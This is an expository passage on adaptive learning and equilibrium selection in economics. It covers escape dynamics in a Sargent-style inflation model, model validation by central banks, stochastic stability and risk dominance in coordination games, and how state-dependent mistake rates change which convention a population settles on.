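Noise can also drive learning away from a bad equilibrium, even when no good equilibrium exists. Cho and colleagues study a government that learns how inflation affects unemployment, using a model that Thomas Sargent had used in 1999 to examine how the United States brought down its post-war inflation.

In each period the government sets a target x for inflation. Actual inflation π and unemployment U, both in per cent, are

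π = x + shock,

U = 5 − (π − x) + another shock.

Each shock has a standard deviation of 0.3. The public knows the inflation target, so only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, and unemployment averages 5 per cent whatever target the government chooses. The government wants to minimise the average of U² + π², where U is unemployment and π is inflation, so its best target is zero.

But the government doesn't know these equations. In the simpler version of the model, it fits a straight line to past data on inflation and unemployment, and leaves out the public's expectations. Suppose it believes that U = 10 − π. It then chooses the inflation target x that minimises x² + (10 − x)², which is 5. Unemployment averages 5 per cent and falls by one point for each point of surprise inflation, both as the line predicts, so the regression returns the same line. The line is wrong only about targets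 that the government doesn't try, such as zero inflation, where it predicts 10 per cent unemployment and the true figure is 5.

This is the only self-confirming equilibrium. Its average loss is about 50, twice the loss at zero inflation. Zero inflation is not self-confirming. If the government held its target at zero, unemployment would still fall when inflation rose unexpectedly, and the regression would give U = 5 − π. The best target would then appear to be 2.5. With that target, the regression would give U = 7.5 − π and the best target would appear to be 3.75. Further rounds would move the target towards 5.

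Cho and colleagues describe the government's learning with two differential equations. Let θ stand for the intercept and slope of its line, and T(θ) for the line that best fits the data when the government acts on θ. Least squares also keeps a running record R of how much inflation has varied, and M(θ) is the value that R would reach if θ stayed fixed. With time measured as the gain multiplied by the number of periods, the mean dynamics are

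dθ/dτ = R⁻¹M(θ)(T(θ) − θ),

while R moves towards M(θ) at the rate M(θ) − R. If R has caught up with M(θ), this is the equation dθ/dτ = T(θ) − θ from learning with shrinking steps. Cho and colleagues show that the mean dynamics lead to the high-inflation equilibrium from every start.

The second equation describes the escape:

dθ/dτ = R⁻¹M(θ)(T(θ) − θ) + v.

The added term v is the average push that an unusual run of shocks gives the government's beliefs. Of all the pushes that would move those beliefs a given distance from equilibrium, v is the one that requires the most likely run of shocks.

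To identify that run, Cho and colleagues replace the normal shocks with coin flips. In the run that leads out of the equilibrium fastest, the two shocks always have the same sign. When inflation is unexpectedly high, an unrelated shock raises unemployment by just enough to cancel the fall in unemployment this would cause. The government sees inflation vary while unemployment stays at 5, concludes that inflation reduces unemployment less than it had thought, and lowers its inflation target. The public expects the cut, so unemployment again stays at 5, which flattens the estimated line further and leads the government to cut again. This continues until inflation is close to zero.

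So the shocks only have to start the process. Once beliefs have moved slightly, the mean dynamics push towards low inflation, although they eventually lead back to 5 per cent. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, an online lecture with code, attributes this to R adjusting with a lag. Inflation had barely varied for a long time, so the new, lower rates have an exceptionally large effect on the least-squares estimates. If R adjusted at once, the mean dynamics would pull the estimated slope back towards −1 at every point along the path.

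At zero inflation the government's target stops moving, so inflation varies only through surprises. Surprise inflation does lower unemployment, so the government slowly returns to its old estimate of the trade-off between the two. In the simulations of Cho and colleagues, inflation stays near 5 per cent for a while, drops abruptly to about zero, climbs gradually back and drops again.

Low-inflation spells are common at ordinary gains. QuantEcon simulated 20,000 periods with a gain of 0.02. The government's target averaged 2.5 per cent, and was above 4 in a tenth of the periods and below 2 in about a third. QuantEcon also ran 400 simulations at each of six gains, starting from the equilibrium. The first escape came after 77 periods on average with a gain of 0.02 and after 406 with a gain of 0.005. At all six gains, every first escape led towards low inflation.

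Escapes are this frequent because V is so small. Cho and colleagues put it at about 0.0005, while the lender's V for leaving its bad forecast is about 350 times as large. At a gain of 0.02, exp(V/η) is only 1.025, so the time to an escape depends almost entirely on how long beliefs take to drift away and travel the escape route. The exponential factor would begin to keep the government at high inflation only at gains of about 0.0005 or less.

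When Cho and colleagues added two past values each of inflation and unemployment to the government's regression, the equilibrium stayed the same, but escapes came earlier at every gain in their simulations. They also calculated a much lower escape cost for this version, but Williams later found that their method did not apply to it. The assumed form of drift in the economy also matters. In earlier simulations by Christopher Sims and Heetaik Chung, whose governments used a different method for tracking drifting coefficients, a government that escaped did so once and then seemed to stay near zero inflation indefinitely.

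The model is harder to assess as an account of American history. Martin Ellison and Tony Yates extended it and concluded that an escape is more likely when there are few shocks for policy to offset. QuantEcon observes that the timing fits poorly, because US core inflation fell in 1980–82, when shocks were unusually large.

### When an escape is an improvement

The government's escapes are improvements because of a particular error in its model, which ignores the public's expectations. The government therefore mistakes the effect of surprises for the effect of policy, and the shocks temporarily hide the evidence for this mistaken belief. Williams finds the same mechanism in other settings, where the people affected would judge its effects differently.

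In one of Williams's examples, a monopolist learns how demand responds to its price. Sales fall by one unit for each unit increase in price, and the most profitable price is 5. But the cost shocks that raise the price also tend to come when demand is weak. The firm blames the whole fall in sales on the price, so it believes demand is twice as sensitive to price as it is and charges 3.33. Occasionally, by chance, the shocks do not show this pattern. The firm then raises its price a little, gets better evidence about demand, and keeps raising the price to about 5 before slowly returning to 3.33. Each escape corrects the firm's belief, raises its profit, and makes its customers pay 50 per cent more.

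If the two kinds of shock are unrelated, the firm's equilibrium belief is correct and the price is already 5. A chance run of misleading data can still move the price, but data from the new price then correct the error instead of adding to it. Williams saw no escapes of comparable size in simulations of millions of periods.

Escapes can also lead away from a correct belief. In Williams's model of a share market, investors estimate how strongly prices respond to dividends, and the only equilibrium is the correct estimate. With a constant gain, their estimates sometimes move far from the correct value and cause large booms and crashes. Williams simulated 20,000 escapes at each of three gains. Investors overestimated the response about as often as they underestimated it at the largest gain, but nearly all the escapes at the smallest gain were overestimates, in line with the escape path predicted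 to be most likely.

### Choosing between models

Escape costs also determine which model survives when a learner has several and drops any that appears to fail. Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study a central bank that uses one model at a time. The bank updates the model's coefficients with a constant gain and keeps testing whether the model still fits. If a test rejects the model, the bank picks its next model at random and may draw the same one again.

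Each model can fit the data that its own use produces, so a rejection usually requires an escape. If model i has escape cost Vᵢ and the bank draws it with probability qᵢ after a rejection, its long-run share of time is proportional to

qᵢ exp(Vᵢ/η).

As the gain shrinks, the model with the highest escape cost takes over, whatever nonzero probability each model has of being drawn.

In Cho and Kasa's first example, this leads to the better policy. The bank chooses between the government's straight line and a model in which inflation has no effect on unemployment, so that the best policy is to aim for zero inflation. In theory, with a gain of 0.01, the bank rejects the straight line about once in 105 periods and the second model about once in 300,000. It rejects the second model so rarely because its beliefs about average unemployment don't affect unemployment, so nothing reinforces an error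 in them. In the simulation, the bank switches to the second model after the first escape and keeps inflation near zero.

Averaging the two models by their probabilities, the usual Bayesian remedy for uncertainty, did worse. Neither model is quite right, because both leave out the public's expectations. The straight line fits better because it can adapt to the resulting feedback, and in the simulation the bank eventually put all its confidence in it.

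In the second example, the bank can explain unemployment by inflation, as before, or inflation by unemployment. Both regressions omit expectations, but the second exaggerates more how many jobs would be lost by lowering inflation. With equal shocks, the second regression leads to 10 per cent inflation instead of 5, and to the same average unemployment. It also has the higher escape cost, because unemployment varies more than inflation, which makes the estimated slope more precise and less likely to wander. A bank that tests its models only for fit will therefore spend most of its time with the worse one. Cho and Kasa point out that a test based on outcomes would favour the first regression.

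The same reasoning applies to the choice of a constant gain. In *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, Cho and Kasa (2016) describe a policymaker who predicts an asset price by averaging the forecasts of two forecasters. One believes that the coefficients of the price equation are constant and uses a shrinking gain, while the other believes that they drift and uses a constant gain. The true coefficients are constant, but expectations of future prices affect current prices. They prove that the weight on the second forecaster still approaches 1, however small it is at the start.

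When the policymaker relies on the second forecaster, that forecaster's continual revisions make prices behave as if the coefficients drifted, and the first forecaster cannot keep up. When the policymaker relies on the first, prices are steady and the second forecaster's revisions only add noise. But a rare run of shocks eventually throws off the first forecaster's estimates. The second adapts faster, so the policymaker starts to shift weight to it. For reasonable parameter values, the variance of prices is then nearly double what it would be if everyone knew the true equation. The first forecaster never finds enough evidence to reject constant coefficients, because slow drift is hard to distinguish statistically from long swings around a fixed value.

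## Rare mistakes in a population and the equilibrium they favour

A single lender leaves an equilibrium when an unusual run of outcomes moves its forecast into the other basin. In a large population no one agent has that much influence, so the population leaves an equilibrium only when many agents depart from their usual rule at about the same time. The number needed in each direction determines which equilibrium the population is in most of the time over the long run.

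### A better convention and a safer one

Suppose ten offices exchange files, and each must choose between two formats. Format 1 is excellent when both sides use it and useless otherwise. Format 2 is less good but works whichever format the other side uses. Each office's payoffs are as follows.

| | Other office uses 1 | Other office uses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own format is 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Own format is 2 | 4 | 6 |

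The numbers come from Bergin and Lipman (1996), *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, and the offices are only an illustration. In each period, every office deals with all the others, using the format that would have done best against their choices in the previous period. If a share x of the other offices use format 2, format 1 earns 8(1 − x) on average and format 2 earns 4 + 2x, so format 2 is better when x exceeds 0.4.

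If three or fewer of the ten offices use format 2, all ten choose format 1 in the next period. If five or more use it, all ten choose format 2. With exactly four, the six users of format 1 each see four of their nine partners on format 2 and switch to it, while the four users of format 2 each see only three and switch to format 1. Six offices then use format 2, and a period later all ten do.

So the group ends up with everyone on format 1 or everyone on format 2, depending on where it starts. Biologists usually test whether a few newcomers with a different strategy would do better than the residents. Newcomers would not do better under either convention, so this test does not distinguish the two.

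### Counting mistakes

Now suppose each office picks the wrong format with a small probability ε in every period, independently of the others. Any set of offices might err at once, so any state of the group can follow any other. The next state depends only on the current one, so the process is a Markov chain. Because every state can follow every other, this chain has exactly one long-run distribution, and the long-run share of time the group spends in each state no longer depends on where it started.

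*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) proposed judging stability by what happens to this distribution as the noise becomes very small. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) applied the idea to populations that learn to play a game. Young's agents have less information than the offices, since each sees only a sample of what others did recently.

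For two conventions, the calculation is short. The group leaves format 1 if at least four offices err in the same period, which at ε = 0.01 has a probability of about two in a million. It leaves format 2 only if at least seven err, with a probability of about one in a trillion. Over a long time the group must move in each direction equally often, because it cannot leave a convention twice without returning in between. As Yildiz, in *Learning*, a set of lecture slides, shows, the ratio of the two long-run shares is therefore the ratio of the two crossing probabilities. For the ten offices,

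time on format 1 / time on format 2 ≈ 120ε⁷ / 210ε⁴ ≈ 0.57ε³.

At ε = 0.01 this is less than one in a million, and it goes to zero as ε does. Only the state in which everyone uses format 2 is stochastically stable, although everyone would earn 8 on format 1 instead of 6.

With more than two conventions, a group may pass through one on its way to another, so comparing them in pairs is not enough. The general method uses what *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) calls the resistance of a transition. When ε is small, the transition's probability is proportional to ε raised to the power of its resistance. If all mistakes are equally likely, the resistance is the smallest number of mistakes that will produce the transition.

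1. Find the states in which the population would stay if nobody erred.
2. Count the fewest mistakes that lead from each of these states to each of the others.
3. Choose one state as the root and draw one arrow out of every other state, so that following the arrows always leads to the root. This is a tree. Add up the mistakes along its arrows, and find the tree with the smallest total for that root.
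4. Repeat this for every root. The states with the lowest total are stochastically stable.

Suppose a group could settle on format A, B or C. Moving the group from A to B takes 3 mistakes, from B to C takes 3, from C to B takes 5, and from B to A takes 4. Moving directly between A and C takes at least as many mistakes as going through B. The smallest total for a tree leading to A is 5 + 4 = 9 mistakes, for a tree leading to B it is 3 + 5 = 8, and for a tree leading to C it is 3 + 3 = 6, so C is stochastically stable.

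The method relies on a formula by Freidlin and Wentzell, in which the long-run probability of a state is proportional to the sum, over all trees leading to it, of the product of the transition probabilities along each tree's arrows. Each product is roughly ε raised to the number of mistakes in the tree, so when ε is tiny, the tree with the fewest mistakes outweighs all the others.

### Risk dominance

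In a game with two strategies, mistakes favour the convention that takes fewer than half the population to establish. Its strategy has the property that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already named *risk dominance*, which means that it is the best choice against an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. Against such an opponent, format 1 earns 4 on average and format 2 earns 5, so format 2 is risk dominant. Mailath and colleagues showed that, in general, the risk-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one when the population is large enough and everyone deals with everyone.

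Risk dominance favours the equilibrium with the higher payoff in some games and not in others. Here format 2 is risk dominant because its two payoffs, 4 and 6, add up to 10, while those of format 1, 8 and 0, add up to 8. If format 2 earned 1 instead of 4 against format 1, its sum would fall to 7, and mistakes would favour format 1, which also has the higher equilibrium payoff. It would then take about 54 per cent of a large population to upset format 1 and 46 per cent to upset format 2. Risk dominance and higher payoff always agree when both strategies earn the same in a mismatch, since the sums then differ only by the equilibrium payoffs.

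The size of the good equilibrium's advantage may not affect which equilibrium is selected. Suppose every office gained an extra 100 whenever its partner used format 1, whatever its own choice. Each office would then earn 108 if all used format 1, but still 6 if all used format 2. An office that used format 2 with a format 1 partner would earn 104. Because an office cannot gain the extra 100 by changing its own format, the threshold stays at 40 per cent and mistakes still lead to the format 2 convention. Selection depends on what an individual loses by choosing wrongly, which can be much less than what the population loses by settling on the worse convention.

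For games with more strategies, the survey *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) gives a stricter version of the condition. If one strategy is the only best reply whenever at least half of the opponents play it, a large population will play that strategy in the long run. Some games have no such strategy, and for those one has to compare the trees.

### How long the favoured equilibrium takes to arrive

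These claims are about an infinitely long span of time, and the waits can be extremely long. The average number of periods before enough offices make mistakes at once is one divided by the probability of that happening in any one period. At ε = 0.01, the average waits are as follows.

| Offices | Mistakes to leave format 1 | Periods | Mistakes to leave format 2 | Periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 5 × 10⁵ | 7 | 9 × 10¹¹ |
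| 20 | 8 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 13 | 10²¹ |
| 100 | 40 | 10⁵² | 61 | 2 × 10⁹⁴ |

If each period lasts a day, ten offices would stay on format 1 for about 1,400 years, and a hundred would stay on it for far longer than the universe has existed. The share of offices that must make a mistake at the same time hardly changes with the size of the group, but in a larger group that share is more offices, and so many independent mistakes rarely coincide. Mailath and colleagues recognised the problem, and Weidenholzer repeats their example of the QWERTY keyboard. Even if a better layout exists, millions of typists will not happen to try it in the same week.

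More frequent mistakes greatly shorten the wait in a small group. If each of the ten offices makes a mistake in a tenth of all periods, the group leaves format 1 after about 80 periods and format 2 after about 110,000. With 100 offices, leaving format 1 still takes around 3 × 10¹⁴ periods.

Because of this slowness, a large, well-mixed population tends to stay for a long time in the equilibrium where it started, whether good or bad, so its history predicts its behaviour much better than stochastic stability does. Economists have responded to this criticism with different assumptions about how agents meet, how change proceeds and how agents choose. In the file-format game, most of these assumptions make the population reach the worse convention sooner.

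### Contagion between neighbours

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that the waiting times depend heavily on who interacts with whom. Suppose 100 offices are arranged in a ring and each exchanges files only with its two neighbours. If one neighbour uses each format, the share using format 2 is one half, which is above 0.4, so the office prefers format 2. Two adjacent offices using format 2 therefore keep each other on it, and the offices on either side of them prefer to switch to it too. A single office's mistake can spread around the whole ring unless that office changes back too quickly.

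If each office reconsiders its choice in about half of all periods and errs 1 per cent of the time, roughly 95 per cent of offices will be using format 2 after some 30 periods. The time is about the same for a million offices, because a longer ring also has more places where a mistake can start to spread. Returning to format 1 is still as hard as before. At least 50 of the 100 offices have to err, because format 2 will spread through the whole ring again if any two adjacent offices are still using it.

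Weidenholzer covers the general case, in which each agent interacts with k neighbours on each side. A block of k adjacent mistakes is enough to start the spread of the risk-dominant strategy, while leaving the risk-dominant convention takes at least N/(k + 1) mistakes, rounded down, in a population of N. The risk-dominant convention is therefore the only stochastically stable one if N is greater than (k + 1)². The wait grows like ε⁻ᵏ, a factor that does not depend on N but rises steeply with k. With four neighbours on each side and ε = 0.01, it is already 10⁸.

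Ellison concluded that history will probably decide the outcome in a large population with uniform matching, but that evolutionary forces may decide it when neighbourhoods are small. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) reports work by Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi in which distant links slow the spread of a convention, though they speed up an epidemic. A disease can spread through a single contact, but switching to format 2 is worthwhile for an office only if enough of its partners use it, and distant links dilute a local cluster of format 2 users by connecting them to offices outside it.

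### Change by small steps

A long wait can also shorten when the population can stop at intermediate states along the way. Ellison's *Basins of Attraction* (2000) uses two numbers to analyse the wait for any convention or set of conventions. The *radius* R is the smallest number of mistakes that can take the population out of the basin of attraction of that convention or set. The *coradius* CR is the number of mistakes needed to reach it from the worst starting point elsewhere. If R is greater than CR, every stochastically stable state lies in the set, and the expected time to reach it is at most of order ε^(−CR). For 100 offices that all deal with one another, format 2 has a radius of 61 and a coradius of 40.

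In the example with formats A, B and C, this test fails for C, because it takes 5 mistakes to leave C but 3 + 3 = 6 to reach it from A. The plain coradius counts all six as if they had to happen together, but the group can stop at B after the first three. It then stays there until at least three more mistakes occur together, and those may well be the three that take it to C. Ellison therefore subtracts the radius of each intermediate convention along the path. B has a radius of 3, so the *modified coradius* of C is 6 − 3 = 3. Since 5 is greater than 3, C must be the stochastically stable convention, as the trees also showed, and the wait to reach it is of order ε⁻³ instead of ε⁻⁶, which at ε = 0.01 is a million instead of a trillion.

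Weidenholzer repeats Ellison's illustration of a mouse that evolves into a bat through two mutations. If a mouse with only a flap of skin can survive, the second mutation has many generations in which to occur. Otherwise, both mutations have to occur together.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and some stochastically stable sets do not meet it. It also does not help with file formats 1 and 2 when everyone deals with everyone, because that group has no intermediate convention to stop at.

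### Choices with more noise

Perhaps the noise should not vanish at all. Kreindler and Young keep it fixed and let everyone respond to the whole population, with no neighbourhoods. When a share x of offices use format 2, an office that reconsiders picks format 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − 2.5x))).

This is the logit rule, applied to the payoffs of the file formats. At x = 0.4, an office picks each format with probability one half, and a higher β makes offices more likely to pick the better format. When nobody uses format 2, an office picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^β), which is the initial error rate.

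In a large population, x follows its mean dynamics. At an initial error rate of 5 per cent, the process has three fixed points, near 0.10, 0.25 and 0.99. If a large population starts on format 1, x stays close to 0.10, and the time it takes to escape grows exponentially with the population's size. At 10 per cent, the two lower fixed points disappear and only one remains, near 0.95. Half the population will then be on format 2 after about seven decisions per office, however large the population is.

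The change occurs at an error rate of about 6 per cent. Kreindler and Young prove a bound for any such game. Let α be the proportion by which the loss from deviating is greater at the risk-dominant equilibrium than at the other one. An office that deviates alone from format 2 loses 6, and one that deviates from format 1 loses 4, so α is 0.5. When β is above 2, selection is fast if

α > (e^(β−1) + 4 − e)/β − 2,

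and when β is 2 or less it is fast for every positive α. A β of 2 means an initial error rate of about 12 per cent. For larger values of α, Kreindler and Young find typical waits of 20 to 50 periods at an error rate of about 5 per cent, similar to those in Ellison's ring.

The population leaves the good equilibrium because that equilibrium no longer exists at this level of noise, not because of luck, so in this respect the result answers a different question. The same equations describe a population whose members choose perfectly but have different fixed tastes, so a moderate spread of preferences may be enough to eliminate the good equilibrium.

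Poor information can have a similar effect. Kreindler and Young describe a result of William Sandholm's for agents who look at only a few others before choosing. If each office looks at two others at random and chooses the best reply to them, it picks format 2 whenever either of them uses it, and x becomes 1 − (1 − x)². A share of 1 per cent grows to about 2 per cent, then 4, then 8, and passes 99 per cent in the ninth round without any mistakes. Any positive starting share, however small, is enough.

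### Learning rules that can favour the better equilibrium

Apart from their mistakes, the offices discussed so far know the best reply or come close to knowing it. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) studies agents who learn badly. From time to time, an agent compares its latest reward, which includes a random personal element, with a fixed aspiration level. If the reward falls short, the agent gives up its strategy and copies that of a randomly chosen agent. Occasionally it miscopies and adopts the other strategy.

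One miscopying is now enough to begin an escape from an equilibrium, because disappointed agents can then move the population the rest of the way to the other one. In an example with 100 agents, the standard model needs 33 simultaneous mistakes, each with a probability of 0.001, and the expected wait is 1.7 × 10⁷² periods. When one miscopying is enough, the expected wait falls to 3 × 10⁵ periods.

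The selected equilibrium can change too. In the standard model the population jumps over the whole basin at once, so only the basin's width counts. Muddlers have to cross it one agent at a time against the pull of learning, as the lender's forecast does, so the strength of that pull matters as well. Let h₁(x) and h₂(x) be the chances that users of formats 1 and 2 give up their format when a share x use format 2. For a large population with rare miscopying, Binmore and Samuelson prove that format 1 is selected if

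∫ ln h₁(x) dx < ∫ ln h₂(x) dx,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1, and format 2 if the inequality is reversed. Logarithms give great weight to very small chances of giving up, which helps an equilibrium where almost everyone is satisfied.

Suppose the aspiration level is 4 and the random part of the reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance of disappointment is then about 0.003 per cent for an office that earns 8 and 2.3 per cent for one that earns 6. The integrals are −2.24 for format 1 and −1.97 for format 2, so the better convention wins despite its smaller basin. If the standard deviation is 2 and the payoffs, basins and aspirations stay the same, the chances of disappointment rise to about 2 and 16 per cent. The integrals become −1.10 and −1.21, and the worse convention wins.

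Muddling only partly answers the waiting-time criticism. It removes the need for many simultaneous mistakes, but large populations may still wait a very long time. With a standard deviation of 2, the wait for 100 offices to leave format 1 contains a factor of about 10²⁴, because near format 1 each step towards format 2 is more likely to be reversed than followed by another.

Imitating successful strategies can help more. Weidenholzer reports a result by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo in which agents meet in random pairs and imitate the strategy that has earned the most on average. If 100 offices use format 2, and two of them choose format 1 by mistake and are paired with each other, those two earn 8 while everyone else earns 6, and the whole population copies them. Moving the population away from format 1 takes at least 34 mistakes. The result depends on the pairing, because if the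 same two offices had to deal with all 99 others, they would earn almost nothing and nobody would copy them.

People who can choose their partners may also find the better convention. In several models that Weidenholzer surveys, people can change location as well as strategy. Someone whose neighbours switch to the safe strategy then moves away instead of copying them, and the places where people play the better strategy attract newcomers. If some people cannot move, both conventions may survive in different places.

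Adding an option that nobody should ever choose can reverse the selection, an objection Weidenholzer attributes to Chongmin Kim and Kam-Chau Wong. Suppose there is a third format so bad that its user loses 3,000 in every exchange, while a partner loses 1,000 if it uses format 1 and 2,000 if it uses format 2. If 100 offices all deal with one another on format 2 and one of them picks format 3 by mistake, each of the others would have done better with format 1, losing 1,000 in total instead of a net 1,412. They switch, and format 1 takes over within two periods. If half of all mistakes lead to format 3, then at ε = 0.01 the switch to format 1 will happen almost at once, whereas leaving format 1 still takes 40 mistakes. Applying the theory therefore requires knowing which mistakes are possible, including those that look irrelevant. On a large ring the effect disappears, because one office's mistake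 affects only its neighbours.

### Populations of retrained models

Mistake counting applies to retrained models only if several of them affect one another's data. Suppose ten lenders share a pool of borrowers, the default rate is f(p) when their average forecast is p, and each lender retrains on that rate. A mistake means publishing 0.9 at the good equilibrium or 0.1 at the bad one, and the forecasts settle between sets of mistakes. Four mistakes raise the average from 0.1 to 0.42, just inside the bad basin. From 0.9, six mistakes lower the average only to 0.42, so leaving the bad basin takes seven.

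The counts are the same as for ten offices, so the lenders also spend nearly all of the long run at the worse equilibrium. With the mirrored response function, the two counts swap, as the escape costs did for a single lender.

The calculation assumes that lenders discard old data. If they retrained on all their records, they could settle permanently at either equilibrium, as they can with shrinking gains. Mistakes also have to be possible in both directions. A rule that forbade any lender at 0.9 to offer easy credit would make the bad equilibrium permanent. As Bergin and Lipman show, the counts decide the outcome only if mistakes are about equally likely at both equilibria.

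Independence of mistakes is probably the hardest assumption to defend for models, because many lenders may buy the same model. If all ten lenders use a single vendor whose model errs for everyone at once, with probability 0.01 per round at either equilibrium, they switch equilibria about every 100 rounds and spend half their time at each. Seven mistakes are then no rarer than four, so neither equilibrium is favoured. Partial sharing mainly affects how quickly lenders switch. 100 lenders with independent errors take more than 10⁴⁸ rounds to leave the good equilibrium, whereas 100 lenders divided equally among ten vendors take 5 × 10⁵.

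If a round takes a month, even 5 × 10⁵ rounds is about 40,000 years, and no model stays in service that long. Jaleel and Shamma likewise argue that because engineered systems have limited lifetimes, their early behaviour matters as much as their long-run behaviour. They compare two learning rules that have the same long-run distribution. Under the first, an agent considers all its possible actions before choosing, and under the second it compares its current action with one randomly chosen alternative. Although agents use more information under the first rule, the population does not necessarily reach the favoured state sooner.

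In such systems a designer may also be able to choose the agents' payoffs. Both of Jaleel and Shamma's rules lead in the long run to the states that maximise a *potential*, a function that changes by exactly as much as an agent's payoff whenever that agent alone changes its action. If a mismatch between two offices has potential 0, the potential is 4 when both use format 1 and 6 when both use format 2, so it ranks format 2 higher even though format 1 gives greater total welfare. A designer could reverse that ranking by making the potential equal to total welfare. Lenders can't redesign their borrowers' responses in this way, but a company that runs many interacting models could in principle redesign the rewards it trains them on.

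## How the pattern of exploration changes the equilibrium selected

Counting mistakes predicts which convention a population will keep only if its members err about equally often at every convention. They may err more often at a worse one, since an office that earns 6 from every exchange and knows it could earn 8 has more reason to try another file format than an office that already earns 8. Bergin and Lipman proved that if mistake rates may differ between states, vanishing noise can select any long-run outcome that was possible without noise.

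### Any convention can win

Without mistakes, the ten offices stay on format 1 or format 2 forever, depending on where they start. Any division of long-run probability between the two conventions is therefore possible. If each state of the group can have its own mistake rate, arbitrarily small positive rates can produce long-run shares of time arbitrarily close to any such division. The theorem requires that mistakes can eventually take the group from any state to any other, that behaviour changes continuously with the rates, and that only a state's own rate affects how mistakes move the group out of it.

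With two conventions, the long-run shares depend on the ratio of the two escape probabilities. Each probability falls continuously to zero as the mistake rate in its own basin does, so two tiny rates can produce any ratio. For more conventions, Bergin and Lipman fix the sum of the mistake rates and vary how they divide it. If some conventions get a rate of zero, the population never leaves them, so they take up all of the long-run time. A fixed-point argument then shows that varying the division produces every possible combination of long-run shares.

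Suppose the offices err with probability ε in format 2's basin and ε^α in format 1's. Leaving format 1 still takes four mistakes at once, which now has probability of about 210ε^(4α). Leaving format 2 still takes seven, with probability of about 120ε⁷. If α is above 7/4, leaving format 1 is less likely than leaving format 2 when ε is tiny, and only format 1 is stochastically stable. In a large population the threshold falls to 3/2, because leaving format 2 takes mistakes by 60 per cent of the population and leaving format 1 takes mistakes by 40 per cent. The results below are for ten offices and a mistake rate of 0.01 on format 2.

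| Mistake rate on format 1 | Power α | Share of time on format 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | less than 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.0003 | 1.75 | 36% |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 98% |

Bergin and Lipman add that mistake rates which differ only by a constant factor leave the standard prediction unchanged. This is true in the limit, but the prediction can fail at a positive noise level. Suppose offices always err a hundredth as often on format 1 as on format 2. Format 2 is then stochastically stable. But when the mistake rate is 0.01 on format 2 and 0.0001 on format 1, as in the last row, the group spends 98 per cent of its time on format 1. It spends more time on format 2 than on format 1 only if the mistake rate on format 2 is below about 0.0026. One can't tell from a single noise level whether the two rates differ by a power or by a factor, so the limit depends on how one assumes the noise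 shrinks.

### A lender that learns faster when defaults are high

The lender's gain η affects selection much as the mistake rate does, because the time the forecast stays near a fixed point grows like exp(V/η), where V is the escape cost. V is about 3.5 times as high at the bad forecast as at the good one, so if the lender uses a gain about 3.5 times as large whenever its forecast is above 0.4, V/η is about the same in both basins. A larger ratio of gains makes the good forecast stochastically stable. Here a constant factor is enough to change which equilibrium is selected, because the gain appears inside the exponential.

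With a gain of 0.01 below 0.4 and 0.035 above it, the lender would leave the bad forecast after roughly 100,000 loans. At 1,000 loans a day, that is about three months, compared with more than 100,000 years when the gain is 0.01 everywhere. The lender would spend roughly 90 per cent of its time near the good forecast, because a larger gain also makes the forecast move faster throughout the bad basin. Raising the gain above 0.4 to 0.05 would increase that share to about 98 per cent. But a larger gain also makes the forecast noisier. Near 0.9, a gain of 0.035 would raise its standard deviation from about 3 percentage points to 5.

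This rule helps borrowers only because its designer judged high default rates to be bad. A lender that raised its gain whenever its squared loss was high would treat the two stable forecasts alike. Tying the gain to profits instead would help borrowers if defaults cost the lender money. But if penalty fees and seized collateral made tight credit more profitable, the lender would use the small gain at 0.9 and the large one at 0.1, so it would almost never leave the bad forecast and would quickly leave the good one.

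### Mistakes that cost more are rarer

If noise can justify any outcome, a prediction needs some account of where the noise comes from. One comes from van Damme and Weibull (2000), in *Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities*. In their model people choose how careful to be, and avoiding mistakes completely is infinitely costly. A person who would lose l by erring picks the mistake probability ε that minimises

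εl + δv(ε),

where v(ε) is the effort of keeping mistakes down to ε and δ is the weight of that effort. If v(ε) = ε − ln ε, the answer is ε = δ/(δ + l). When δ is small, a mistake that costs half as much is therefore about twice as common.

An office that switches alone loses 4 by leaving format 1 and 6 by leaving format 2, so mistakes are about 1.5 times as common under format 1. Upsetting format 2 takes more mistakes than upsetting format 1, and each of those mistakes is rarer. The same holds for the risk-dominant convention in any symmetric game with two conventions, because a lone deviator always loses more by leaving it.

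When two different populations play each other, the argument is less secure. Suppose each player chooses A or B. If both choose A, the first player gets 5 and the second gets 1. If both choose B, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything. A is risk dominant, but the second player loses only 1 by leaving it, the smallest loss from any mistake at either equilibrium. Van Damme and Weibull prove that the standard prediction still holds if all mistake probabilities shrink at the same rate, as they do when the cost of care is logarithmic. They also construct a cost function and a sequence of ever smaller δ along which mistakes that lose a player 1 become so much more common than mistakes that lose 2 that the populations end up at B.

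Kolstad, in *Evolution with Mutations Driven by Control Costs* (2005), objects that the result for symmetric games comes from the assumption that people look at payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not from the costs of care. This assumption determines which format the offices err on more often. An office loses less from a mistake on format 1 than on format 2, so offices that take care in proportion to that loss err more often on format 1. But offices also earn more on format 1, so those that experiment when they are dissatisfied with their earnings err more often on format 2.

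### Log-linear learning

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, studies noise that depends on payoff differences. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time reconsiders, and it picks each action by the logit rule, with odds of

exp(β × payoff advantage).

Under log-linear learning, the odds of a mistake are exp(−4β) for an office on format 1 and exp(−6β) for an office on format 2, which is the first figure raised to the power 3/2. If an office on format 1 makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, an office on format 2 therefore makes one only 0.1 per cent of the time. This is the kind of difference in powers that Bergin and Lipman describe, but here it makes mistakes rarer on format 2, which mistake counting already favours.

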